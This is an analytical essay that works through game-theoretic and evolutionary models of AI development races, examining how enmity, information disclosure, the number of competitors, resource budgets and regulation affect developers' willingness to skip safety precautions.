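At *e* = 1, public information is at least as dangerous as private information. But with two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, public information is safer, with a 42% risk of disaster against 56% with private information. Private information is dangerous when the winner has low capability, as every possible winner does here. A team would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, but the maximum is 1, so even the most capable team possible would choose only *s* = 0.67. With public information, the leader's choice of safety depends only on the size of its lead. It chooses complete safety when it is at least 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time.

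As µ rises, private information becomes safer again, in this example once µ passes about 1.67. A weak team can win only if all the teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. The chance that the top two teams are close in ability shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

Public information allows several equilibria whenever *e* is below 1, and Armstrong and colleagues use the safest. The second team will lose, so its safety level has no effect on its payoff, and it might as well take no precautions. The leader would then have to reduce its safety level from Δ/*e* to Δ to stay ahead. If the teams behaved like this with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the disaster probability would be 67% instead of 42%, and public information would be the more dangerous condition. A small element of chance in who wins is enough to rule this out, because the second team might then win and would want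 its system to work. The reversal is therefore probably sound, but it depends on this small addition to the model.

Adding teams can unexpectedly make disaster less likely. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the disaster probability from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to have low capability.

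That explanation is incomplete for these numbers, because extra competition also raises the capability at which a team chooses complete safety, from 1.5 to 3. This increases the chance that the winner takes some risk from 14% to 24%. But if the winner among five teams does take a risk, its capability tends to be near the top of the risk-taking range, where teams skip few precautions. Its average chance of causing a disaster is then one-sixth, compared with one-third when there are two teams. This reduction slightly outweighs the increased chance that the winner takes some risk. At µ = 10 both effects make five teams safer, and the disaster probability falls from 0.75% to 0.04%.

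### The advice and how far it follows

Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little extra speed, but they doubt that anyone can do much to change how much speed it brings, since that depends largely on the technology. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity, which groups and nations might do by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

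Reducing *e* lowers the risk of disaster much more when capabilities are public than when they are private. With two teams and µ = 1, an *e* of 0.01 gives a disaster probability of 1% with public information. With private information the probability is still 34%, even though the teams hardly mind who wins. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it has little reason to take precautions, and its score stays near 0. A slightly abler team would rather win than let that team win, because its own system would be a bit safer. But to stay ahead of a score of 0, it must keep its safety level below its capability. The same reasoning applies to each abler team in turn. Goodwill doesn't remove this pressure, because each team is partly racing to keep less careful teams from winning.

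The advice on the number of teams is to encourage mergers. Having more teams is safer in some cases, but a merger can reduce risk by much more than it increases it. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, merging five teams into two adds 0.7 percentage points of risk if capabilities are private and removes about 15 if they are public. Somebody who doesn't know which is the case would therefore do better to favour the merger. The model ignores any extra capability that a merged team might have, which could widen its lead.

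Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing knowledge of capabilities when ability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret otherwise. They acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Keeping capabilities secret conflicts with lowering enmity, because the talks and joint projects that lower enmity would also reveal to each team how close its rivals are. The Prague workshop's warning that sensible-looking cooperation can backfire applies here.

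### What the results depend on

In the model, any advantage in score guarantees victory, so two teams that know they are equally able give up all their precautions. If luck also played a part, they might keep some. For example, suppose each team has a 50% chance of winning, and cutting its safety by 0.01 raises that chance to 51%. With *e* = 1, both teams then choose *s* = 0.5. If the same cut raised the chance only to 50.5%, both would choose complete safety. The calculation is the same as in the no-information case, except that the uncertainty comes from luck rather than from the teams' ignorance of their abilities.

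Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that public information is worse than private information only when a small lead nearly settles the race. The advantage of knowing nothing is more robust, at least in principle, but few teams can choose to remain ignorant of their own ability.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, or dislike of losing. If two teams differ in enmity and capabilities are public, only the second team's enmity affects the outcome. The leader wants to win in any case, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, where *e* is the second team's enmity, because that is the highest level at which the second team will not try to overtake. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the second team's enmity is only 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety, even if it hates its rival. If the second team's enmity is 1,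 the leader's safety level is 0.3, even if the leader is friendly. A policy that makes the leader more generous does nothing here unless it also makes the second team less afraid of losing, for instance by promising it a share of the gains.

The model assumes that safety work always slows a team down. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes an objection from Miles Brundage, later one of Askell's co-authors. He thinks it is unclear whether safety and capability are separate in practice. Customers might reward ethical companies, and an AI that works closely with people over long periods might have to be safe to be useful. If precautions added to a team's score, every team would choose complete safety and none of the model's dangers would arise. One reader replied that the cases worth worrying about are those in which incentives do not already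 favour safety. That is a good reason to study the pessimistic case, but it doesn't show that developers actually face it.

The model gives more reason for optimism about safety research that reduces how much precautions lower a team's score. If complete safety lowered the score by half a point instead of one, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the danger would fall (or stay at 0) whatever the teams knew. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a different model, in which a safety breakthrough can leave companies' deployed systems as risky as before, for instance because companies use it to improve performance instead of safety.

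**A disaster that depends only on the winner.** The model assumes that once one team has built its AI, the other teams' systems no longer matter. When capabilities are public, however, the second team takes fewer precautions than the leader. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues use, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e* and the second team's is 1 − *e* times as high. At *e* = 1, the second team takes no precautions, so disaster would be certain if it deployed its system after losing. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the safety levels are 0.6 and 0.3. The disaster probability is then 40% if only the winner's system matters, but 82% if both teams deploy and either system can independently cause a disaster. If the teams expected both systems to be deployed, they might choose different safety levels, but not necessarily higher ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes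 more dangerous as the loser's precautions have more effect on the risk, because each team's precautions then partly benefit the other. The model's disaster probabilities are therefore probably too low for a technology that several developers will end up deploying.

**A disaster no worse than the worst defeat.** As in the two-developer game, a team with *e* = 1 that expects to lose would be no worse off in a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be worse than a safe win is good. Each of two states either pauses, which the paper treats as completely safe, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose the states are equally able, the winner takes everything, and chance plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper). According to the paper's formulas, a state that expects its rival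 to pause will also pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the ratio is at least 8.9, it will pause whatever its rival does. Between these figures the game is a stag hunt. In the 2013 model the ratio is effectively 0, because a disaster only leaves a team with nothing. So whether close rivals must race each other to disaster depends on how much worse than defeat they believe a disaster would be.

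Each team chooses its safety level once, and all choose at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions in response to the others. But teams that respond to one another also learn about one another, so information that is private at the start might not stay private. Teams might also slow down and speed up again, as the firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where each firm chooses its speed at every date.

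In the one-move model with public information, a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a bigger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A follower that has time to act may therefore be most dangerous when it is far behind and enmity is high. In the 2013 model, the leader would often take every precaution in that situation.

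## What rivals know and how resources are divided

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, precautions slow every team equally, and each team chooses once. Later models relax these assumptions by letting luck help decide the winner, having firms split one budget between speed and safety, or letting rivals wait until they understand the technology better. These models differ on whether developers do less safety work when another rival joins the race or when they can see one another's progress.

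### How far a lead settles the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the 2013 payoffs and the rule that a score is capability minus safety level, with capability again random between 0 and µ. But their race has only two states, and the higher score no longer guarantees victory. A state that leads by *g* points wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*mg*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance, and at *m* = 50 it gives more than 99%. The 2013 model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

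*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, links decisiveness to how powerful AI is developed. If developers can build it by running known methods on more computing power, a lead in computing power may settle the race. If they still need an unknown algorithm, a weaker developer might find it first. Unpredictable breakthroughs could therefore make a race safer, because a developer gains less by skipping precautions for a small lead.

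When neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose *s* = µ/(2*e*[*F*(µ) − *F*(0)]), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *F*(*c*) is the chance that a state with capability *c* beats a random rival that takes equal precautions. In the 2013 model, the most capable possible state always wins and the least capable never does, so *F*(µ) − *F*(0) equals 1. If luck also affects who wins, this difference is smaller and both states choose more safety.

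When each state knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = ∫*F*(*c*)ᵉd*c* / *F*(*x*)ᵉ, where the integral covers every *c* up to *x* and *s* is again capped at 1. More capable states still take more precautions and have higher scores. As *m* approaches infinity, the formula approaches the 2013 rule for two teams, *s* = *x*/(*e* + 1).

When capabilities are public, no simple formula covers every gap, but one does cover equally able states. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4. Weighing this gain against the added risk, as in the 2013 model, gives *s* = 2/(*em*). Solving the model for other gaps, with *e* = 0.9, gives these disaster probabilities:

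| Decisiveness | Equally able | Leader 0.5 ahead | Leader 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| *m* = 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| *m* infinite | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race much safer. It makes a lopsided race slightly more dangerous, because it sometimes lets the follower win, and the follower takes fewer precautions than the leader.

### When disclosure raises the risk

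Whether disclosure is dangerous overall depends on how often it reveals a close race and how strongly the states react. Emery-Xu and colleagues use µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9 in their main example. Averaging over all the capabilities the two states might have, their formulas give roughly these disaster probabilities:

| Decisiveness | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
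| *m* = 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| *m* = 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| *m* = 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| *m* infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the crossover at *m* = 6. Below it, disclosure makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and states that learn they are close gain little from a small cut in safety. Above it, the harm from revealing close races outweighs the benefit from revealing wide gaps. Risk changes faster with *m* when information is public, because a small cut in safety has the most effect on who wins when the race is close. With private information, much of the risk comes from weak states that don't know how far behind they are.

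The 2022 draft says the 2013 warning about public information holds only for extreme values of *m*. That claim seems too strong for this example. At the crossover, a state that is 0.1 behind still has a 35% chance of winning, so disclosure can be harmful even when luck matters a good deal in close races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly, but by 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. In the space race, publicity had the opposite effect, because the launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. In both cases,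 states hurried because of what they believed about a rival. The cases provide less evidence about safety, since they mostly concern missiles and launches rather than omitted precautions.

The model also fixes what developers know, while real developers choose what to reveal. A developer with a large lead might want to show it so that its rivals give up. Once rivals expect this, they may take silence as a sign that the race is close.

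### Dividing one budget among more firms

In these models, a team can take complete precautions whatever its resources, and loses only speed by doing so. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm scarce resources to divide between speed, which improves its chance of reaching general AI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

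A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Identical firms share a pool of resources equally, and each spends a fraction *z* of its share on speed and the rest on safety. If they all spent everything on speed, general AI would arrive at a rate of 0.5 per year, and the rate falls in proportion if they spend less. The winner's system causes doom with probability *z*, in which case every firm gets −1. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 0. Firms discount future payoffs at 5% a year.

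Let *U* be a firm's expected payoff from the race, after discounting. If the firm succeeds now, its expected payoff is (1 − *z*) − *z*, or 1 − 2*z*. Moving resources to speed makes success more likely, but it also makes the system less safe, which takes off another 2*z*. Success also ends the race, so the firm gives up *U*. It therefore stops adding speed when 1 − 4*z* = *U*, or *z* = (1 − *U*)/4, so a firm with a higher expected payoff from the race puts less into speed.

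| Firms | Probability of doom | Value to each firm if general AI arrives | Probability of doom with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.71 | 12% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.17 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | −0.22 | 30% |

A firm with no rivals hurries only to get the prize sooner. With five firms, each wins a fifth of the time but suffers from doom whichever firm causes it. Each firm's prospects are therefore worse than a lone firm's, so it has less to lose by hurrying. The sizes of these effects depend on the invented numbers, but their directions match the results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

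### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a *critical market size*. Below this number of firms, each has a positive expected payoff from general AI being achieved. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, yet the firms still race.

In the simplified model, the arrival of general AI is worth (1 − *z*)/*n* − *z* to each of *n* firms, where *z* is the probability of doom. The first term is the firm's share of the safe victories, and the second is its loss from doom. The two terms are equal when there are three firms. If the loss from doom were only a quarter of the gain from winning, they would be equal at six firms.

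With five firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built general AI. But a firm that quits still faces about a 27% chance of doom when a rival succeeds, with no chance of the prize, so arrival is worth −0.27 to it, compared with −0.13 if it stays in the race. Quitting would delay arrival a little, but not by enough to make up the difference. Dziuda gives a similar explanation in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that since doom would also affect firms outside the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

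More resources per firm always bring general AI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. In the simplified model, this happens because discounting gives firms opposite motives on the two sides. Below the critical size, general AI's arrival is good for a firm, so impatience is a reason to hurry. With more resources it will arrive soon anyway, so impatience matters less and the firm can put more into safety. Above the critical size, arrival is bad for the firm on average, so the firm has a reason to delay it. When every firm has more resources, one firm's restraint delays arrival less, so each firm shifts towards speed.

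A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among many firms safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capability. Applying this advice requires knowing whether an industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on how bad the firms think doom would be.

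In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a much worse catastrophe does not slow the race, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when players decide when to deploy. In the simplified model above, a larger loss does make firms more careful, because a firm's own spending on safety changes the risk if it wins. Fear of a shared disaster has much less effect on a developer that believes the danger will be the same whoever wins.

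### A follower that can wait or gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over many periods. Each state can see the other's technical knowledge. Knowledge has three levels, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is safe and certain to work. The payoffs are equivalent to those in the 2013 model with *e* below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

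Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait for the third, each loses the race half the time, for an expected loss of *e*/2. Let *L* be the chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, including a small chance, δ₁, of disaster. The attempt reduces a state's expected loss from defeat by *Le*/2 but adds an expected loss of δ₁ from disaster. Both states therefore wait if *Le* is no more than 2δ₁, and otherwise both may deploy the weaker version.

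A follower at the first level has only that weaker version and understands it less well, so its chance of causing a disaster is δ₀ instead of δ₁. But if it is almost certain to lose by waiting, an attempt saves it nearly *Le*, twice as much as it would save a state level with its rival. In one of the paper's examples, δ₁ is 1% and δ₀ is 11%. If *L* is 0.14, a follower with *e* = 0.6 saves at most 0.084 by making an attempt, which is less than δ₀, so it waits. At *e* = 0.9 it saves about 0.126, which is more than δ₀, so it makes the attempt.

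The effect of a gap therefore depends on enmity and on how well the follower's technology works. When enmity is high and the technology works well, the race becomes safer as the follower catches up, because the follower can then use the same weapon with a 1% risk per attempt instead of 11%. When enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the follower holds back while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues say that capable but frustrated followers may also make leaders reckless, since a leader can try to win before the follower causes a disaster.

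Because states can choose to wait, safety research can also make disaster more likely. In another example, with *e* = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower waits, and above 20% both wait until one of them learns more. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would stop waiting and deploy their most powerful versions. A large enough improvement in safety would still lower it. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium, so a real race with the same incentives could be more dangerous.

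### Whether another rival means less safety work

In the simplified budget model, each additional ordinary firm reduces safety. Additional teams sometimes lowered the risk in the 2013 model, but only because teams differed in ability, whereas the ordinary firms in the budget model are identical. Whether a new rival makes a race safer therefore depends partly on whether it might be better at the work than existing developers.

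The effect of a newcomer also depends on its goals. UChicago Harris reports that a public project designed to put safety first could improve the overall outcome. If such a project joins two private firms in the simplified model and spends only 10% of its share of the pool on speed, the probability of doom is 21%, compared with 22% for two private firms alone and 25% for three. The two private firms spend slightly more of their budgets on speed than they did without the project (23%), but the project sometimes wins, and its system is much safer.

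Stafford and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that additional rivals would make level states less willing to wait. The calculation above supports this. If three level states all wait, each loses two-thirds of the time, so an attempt with the weaker version avoids a larger expected loss. For *L* = 0.14 and δ₁ = 1%, adding the third state lowers the enmity at which states stop waiting from 0.14 to 0.11. A newcomer that is far behind and has poor technology might stay out of the race, so its arrival need not change anything.

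Additional rivals matter more if their systems can cause a disaster even after they lose. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' calculation for two states, with *e* = 0.9, µ = 1.44, infinite decisiveness and no information, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, and 0.44 if the loser's matter equally.

### Whether seeing a rival's progress means less safety work

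The budget model has no hidden capabilities, so it cannot settle this question. The other two models seem to disagree. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is dangerous for states to discover that a race is close, while Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. This is partly because states in the Emery-Xu model choose once and cannot wait for a safer technology, whereas states that are level in the Stafford model can wait and each have an even chance of winning if they do.

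Luck accounts for another part of the difference between the two models. Stafford and colleagues assume that a follower's chance of success with a given version does not depend on how far ahead the leader is, so a gamble can always pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model behaves similarly when the race is mostly luck. At *m* = 2, the risk is zero when the states are level and 5% when one is half a point ahead. The models' results differ most for races in which a small lead is decisive.

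"Revealing progress" also means different things in the two models. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state learns where it stands from disclosure, but its technology does not improve. Real leaks and spying may provide both information and better technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leak that lets a capable follower catch up could reduce the risk when enmity is high, but a leak that turns a hopeless follower into a capable one could greatly increase it.

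A developer can also reveal its precautions instead of its capability. UChicago Harris says that competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In the simplified model with two firms, if one commits to spending only 10% on speed, the other cuts its share from 22% to just under 20%. An inspector could therefore encourage caution by confirming that a developer was keeping its safety commitments. If the inspector did not publish how close the developer was to general AI, the inspection would not tell rivals that the race was close.

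## Repeated races in which developers copy what pays

Evolutionary game theory does not assume, as the models above do, that developers know the payoffs and reason their way to an equilibrium. It comes from biology, where strategies spread if they leave more offspring. Each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, plays against the others and collects payoffs. From time to time, one member compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the other's strategy if it earned more. Occasionally a member switches strategy at random, which can bring back a strategy that had died out. The researcher works out how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

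*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an AI race among 100 developers. A developer copies the strategy of another whose payoff is higher by *g* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*g*)), where β measures how strongly developers respond to success. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the gap. At β = 0.1, it is 73% for a gap of 10 and more than 99% for a gap of 50. Developers also switch strategies at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next random switch.

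### The rules of the race

Developers race in pairs over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes precautions (Safe) or skips them to go faster (Unsafe). Here *s* stands for speed, whereas in the 2013 model it stood for the safety level.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Rounds that a careful developer needs to finish | 100 or 1,000,000 |
| *B* | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
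| *b* | Market income that the two developers share each round | 4 |
| *c* | Cost of precautions each round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed of Unsafe, if the speed of Safe is 1 | 1.5 |
| *p_r* | Chance that a developer who always plays Unsafe has a setback and loses everything | varies |
| *p_fo* | Chance in each round that someone finds out an Unsafe developer, who then earns no market income in that round | varies |

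A developer who always plays Unsafe needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so it beats a careful rival and takes the whole prize. Two equally fast developers split the prize. Developers divide the market income in proportion to their speed, so a hasty developer facing a careful one gets 2.4 of the 4 units, and the careful one gets 1.6, from which it pays its cost of 1. A developer who plays Unsafe half the time has half the risk of a setback of one who always does.

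The population contains up to three strategies. *Always safe* and *always unsafe* never change their move. *Conditionally safe* plays Safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. This kind of reciprocity often sustains cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### Two thresholds for a short race

If *W* is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so a rough calculation can leave out the market income and the cost of precautions. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round. A hasty developer finishes *s* times as fast, so it collects the prize at *s* times the rate, provided that it has no setback. In units of *B*/*W*, the payoffs are:

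| Own strategy | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *p_r*)*s* | (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2 |

If everyone is careful, each developer gets 1/2. If everyone is hasty, each gets (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2. Universal care is therefore better for the developers when *p_r* is above the *welfare threshold*, 1 − 1/*s*.

In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over from the other is the one that earns more when developers are evenly split between the two. A careful developer then averages 1/4, because it gets 1/2 against careful rivals and nothing against hasty ones. A hasty developer averages 3(1 − *p_r*)*s*/4. Care is therefore more likely to take over only when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the *imitation threshold*.

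With *s* = 1.5, the welfare threshold is 0.33 and the imitation threshold is 0.78. Suppose *p_r* is 0.6. Careful developers racing each other earn 50 per round, and hasty ones earn 30. But a hasty developer earns 60 when it meets a careful one, which gets none of the prize. Other developers see this and copy the hasty one, until all of them are hasty and earn 30. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, because developers there skip safety although they would all earn more if none did. Above the zone, imitation leads developers to take care without regulation. Haste also spreads below the zone, but there developers earn more by being hasty than they would if all were careful.

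The change around the imitation threshold can be steep. An earlier version, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), reports that the population consists of always-unsafe developers 81% of the time when *p_r* is 0.75, and practically never when it is 0.9. The change was this steep even though β was only 0.01, which means developers responded weakly to payoffs.

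Part of the dilemma zone is a stag hunt. Haste is the best reply to care only while *p_r* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 in this example. Between 0.67 and 0.78, two developers who reasoned about their choices and trusted each other would both stay careful. Developers who copy others still tend towards haste in this range, because a hasty developer does better on average when the population is divided.

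Conditional safety hardly helps in a short race. It is a round behind by the time it responds to a hasty rival, and any lead wins the race, as in the 2013 model. The dilemma zone is widest when haste brings little extra speed, because a narrow win still takes the whole prize but a small gain in speed adds little for the developers as a group. The zone runs from 0.09 to 0.70 if Unsafe is 10% faster, and from 0.67 to 0.89 if it is three times as fast.

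Careful development is harder to sustain in larger races. When *N* developers race at once, the imitation threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five developers it is 0.94. The welfare threshold stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone widens by the full increase in the imitation threshold. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one hasty developer, who then wins.

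### When the model favours speed

Below the welfare threshold, the model implies that hasty developers should be left alone. With *s* = 1.5, for example, it implies that finishing 50% faster is worth a 30% chance of losing everything. That conclusion depends heavily on counting payoffs per round, which suits a company that can finish one product and start on the next, but general AI might be a prize that somebody wins only once.

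If the calculation counts the prize once, two careful developers get *B*/2 each and two hasty ones get (1 − *p_r*)*B*/2 each. Universal care is then better than universal haste at any level of risk, so the range in which haste was better disappears. The imitation threshold is 0.67 whatever the speed of Unsafe, and the dilemma zone covers every risk below it. Arriving earlier could restore some of the case for speed if it were valuable in itself, but the modeller would have to specify that value.

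"Better for all" also means better for all developers, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff in a population made up only of developers. This measure leaves out people injured by an unsafe system and patients who would benefit from an earlier medical breakthrough. The model can therefore show when a rule would reduce developers' earnings, but it takes a further argument to show that the rule would be bad for society.

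### Near and distant prizes

With the values in the table, the prize and the market are worth the same per round when *W* is 2,500. In a much longer race, developers compete mainly for market income. At a million rounds, for example, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round.

Extra speed then brings no collective gain, because two equally fast developers share the same 4 units however fast they go. Two hasty developers gain only what they save by skipping precautions. If nobody inspects them, each earns 2(1 − *p_r*) per round, compared with 1 for each of two careful developers, so the welfare threshold is 0.5, or 2*c*/*b* in general.

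Conditional safety becomes effective because its slow first round is only one of a million rounds. By Han and colleagues' formulas, imitation favours it over always unsafe when the risk *p_r* is above 0.25. For always safe, the risk must be above 0.64, because it keeps losing market share to rivals that skip safety work.

A regulator may therefore need opposite rules for the two kinds of race. Suppose *p_r* is 0.4. In the near race, developers tend to become hasty and earn 45 per round from the prize, when they would earn 50 by being careful, so a rule requiring precautions would help them. In the distant race, conditional safety tends to displace haste, although hasty developers would earn 1.2 per round and careful ones earn 1. A rule requiring precautions would keep developers at the lower payoff, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking instead.

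Inspection also works differently in the two races. In the near race, an Unsafe developer who is found out loses at most 4 units of market income in that round but can still win a prize worth 100 or more per round, so even certain detection in every round would barely deter it. Han and colleagues tried extending the loss of market income over many later rounds, but this changed nothing in the near race because the developer could still win the prize. In the distant race, inspection takes away most of what a developer is competing for. If *p_fo* is 0.5, the welfare threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and imitation favours always safe over always unsafe at any risk. Han and colleagues find that less inspection raises developers' payoffs when setbacks are unlikely, while an intermediate amount is best when setbacks are likely. Their later *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through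 Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds penalties and rewards to the model.

The advice to encourage risk-taking seems to depend heavily on the assumed cost of precautions. In the main example, precautions cost 1 per round, which is half of a developer's share of the market. If they cost 0.2 instead, the welfare threshold without inspection falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so haste is collectively better only when setbacks are quite rare.

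A conditionally safe developer that meets a hasty one plays Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the model oddly takes nothing off its payoff for the risk of a setback. If the developer bore the same risk as its rival, imitation would favour it only when that risk was above 0.5. This is also the welfare threshold, so conditional developers would no longer be more cautious than was good for them.

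A regulator also has to know which kind of race is under way, and developers may not know either. Han and colleagues warned in 2019 that advertising general AI as imminent could accelerate the race and reduce precautions. In the model's terms, developers who believed such advertising would treat a distant prize as a near one. The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, makes a similar point with the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences.

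### Unequal numbers of connections

In the original model, any developer can race or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, where each races and copies only its neighbours and adds up its payoffs from all its races. The simulations use just two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

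On a square grid, the results hardly differ from those of the original model, whether each developer has four neighbours or eight. They change much more on *scale-free* networks, in which most developers have few connections and a few *hubs* have very many. With 1,000 developers and an average of four connections each, unsafe play becomes less common over most of the range of risks and speeds. The reduction is greater when a developer's neighbours also tend to be connected to each other.

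An invented example suggests why hubs matter. In a near race with *p_r* = 0.5, a careful hub with 40 neighbours, half of them careful, earns about 1,000 per round from the prize. A hasty neighbour with only two connections earns at most 150, so it will almost certainly copy the hub. As more neighbours become careful, the hub's income rises towards 2,000. A hasty hub in the same position starts with 2,250, but its income falls towards 1,500 as its neighbours copy it. Because being copied changes hubs' incomes in this way, careful hubs end up earning more than hasty ones and are more likely to be copied.

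Regulation is still needed when connections are unequal. In the near race, unsafe play persists in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where setbacks are less likely. In the distant race, Cimpeanu and colleagues find that scale-free networks allow more risk-taking where haste is better for the group, but sometimes also where it is worse.

They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In a near race with *p_r* = 0.5, converting the hubs greatly reduced unsafe play among everyone else. At *p_r* = 0.1, where speed is preferable in the model, the others slowed down much more gradually. A regulator unsure of the risk might therefore begin with the hubs, since a mistake there would do less harm. In the distant race, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 safe, even when unsafe play would have given them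 higher payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of an evenly connected population permanently safe, the rest hardly responded.

These results depend on developers copying whoever has the largest total income. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, scale-free networks behaved much like evenly connected populations. A small company might well look at profit per product, or at the success of companies its own size, before imitating a much larger one. The network results are also more relevant to an industry with many firms than to the few laboratories closest to general AI. If those laboratories all compete directly with one another, none has more connections within the group than the rest.

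### Does imitation describe a handful of laboratories?

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later review, still illustrates the model with 100 development teams. But Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, the research agenda behind the model, expected that a race might eventually narrow to a few teams or even two. Applying the imitation formula to smaller populations, with *s* = 1.5 and developers still racing in pairs, gives these thresholds for a near race:

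| Developers in the population | Imitation favours care when *p_r* is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | never |

The threshold rises because no developer races against itself. If four developers are evenly split, each careful one has one careful rival and two hasty ones, while each hasty one has two careful rivals to exploit. With only two developers, unless a setback is certain, a hasty one always earns more than the careful one it has beaten, so copying can only spread haste. The welfare threshold stays at 0.33 throughout. If a few laboratories copied whichever of them earned most, the original model would be too optimistic about them.

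Laboratories might not be able to copy in the way the model requires. Developers in the model compare payoffs that include the prize and the risk of a setback, and nobody has yet seen either from a finished race to general AI. A laboratory can observe its rivals' market income, and without inspection, Unsafe earns more of it in every round, whichever move the rival makes. Laboratories that copied visible success would therefore become hasty whatever the value of *p_r*, and the risk thresholds would not apply to them.

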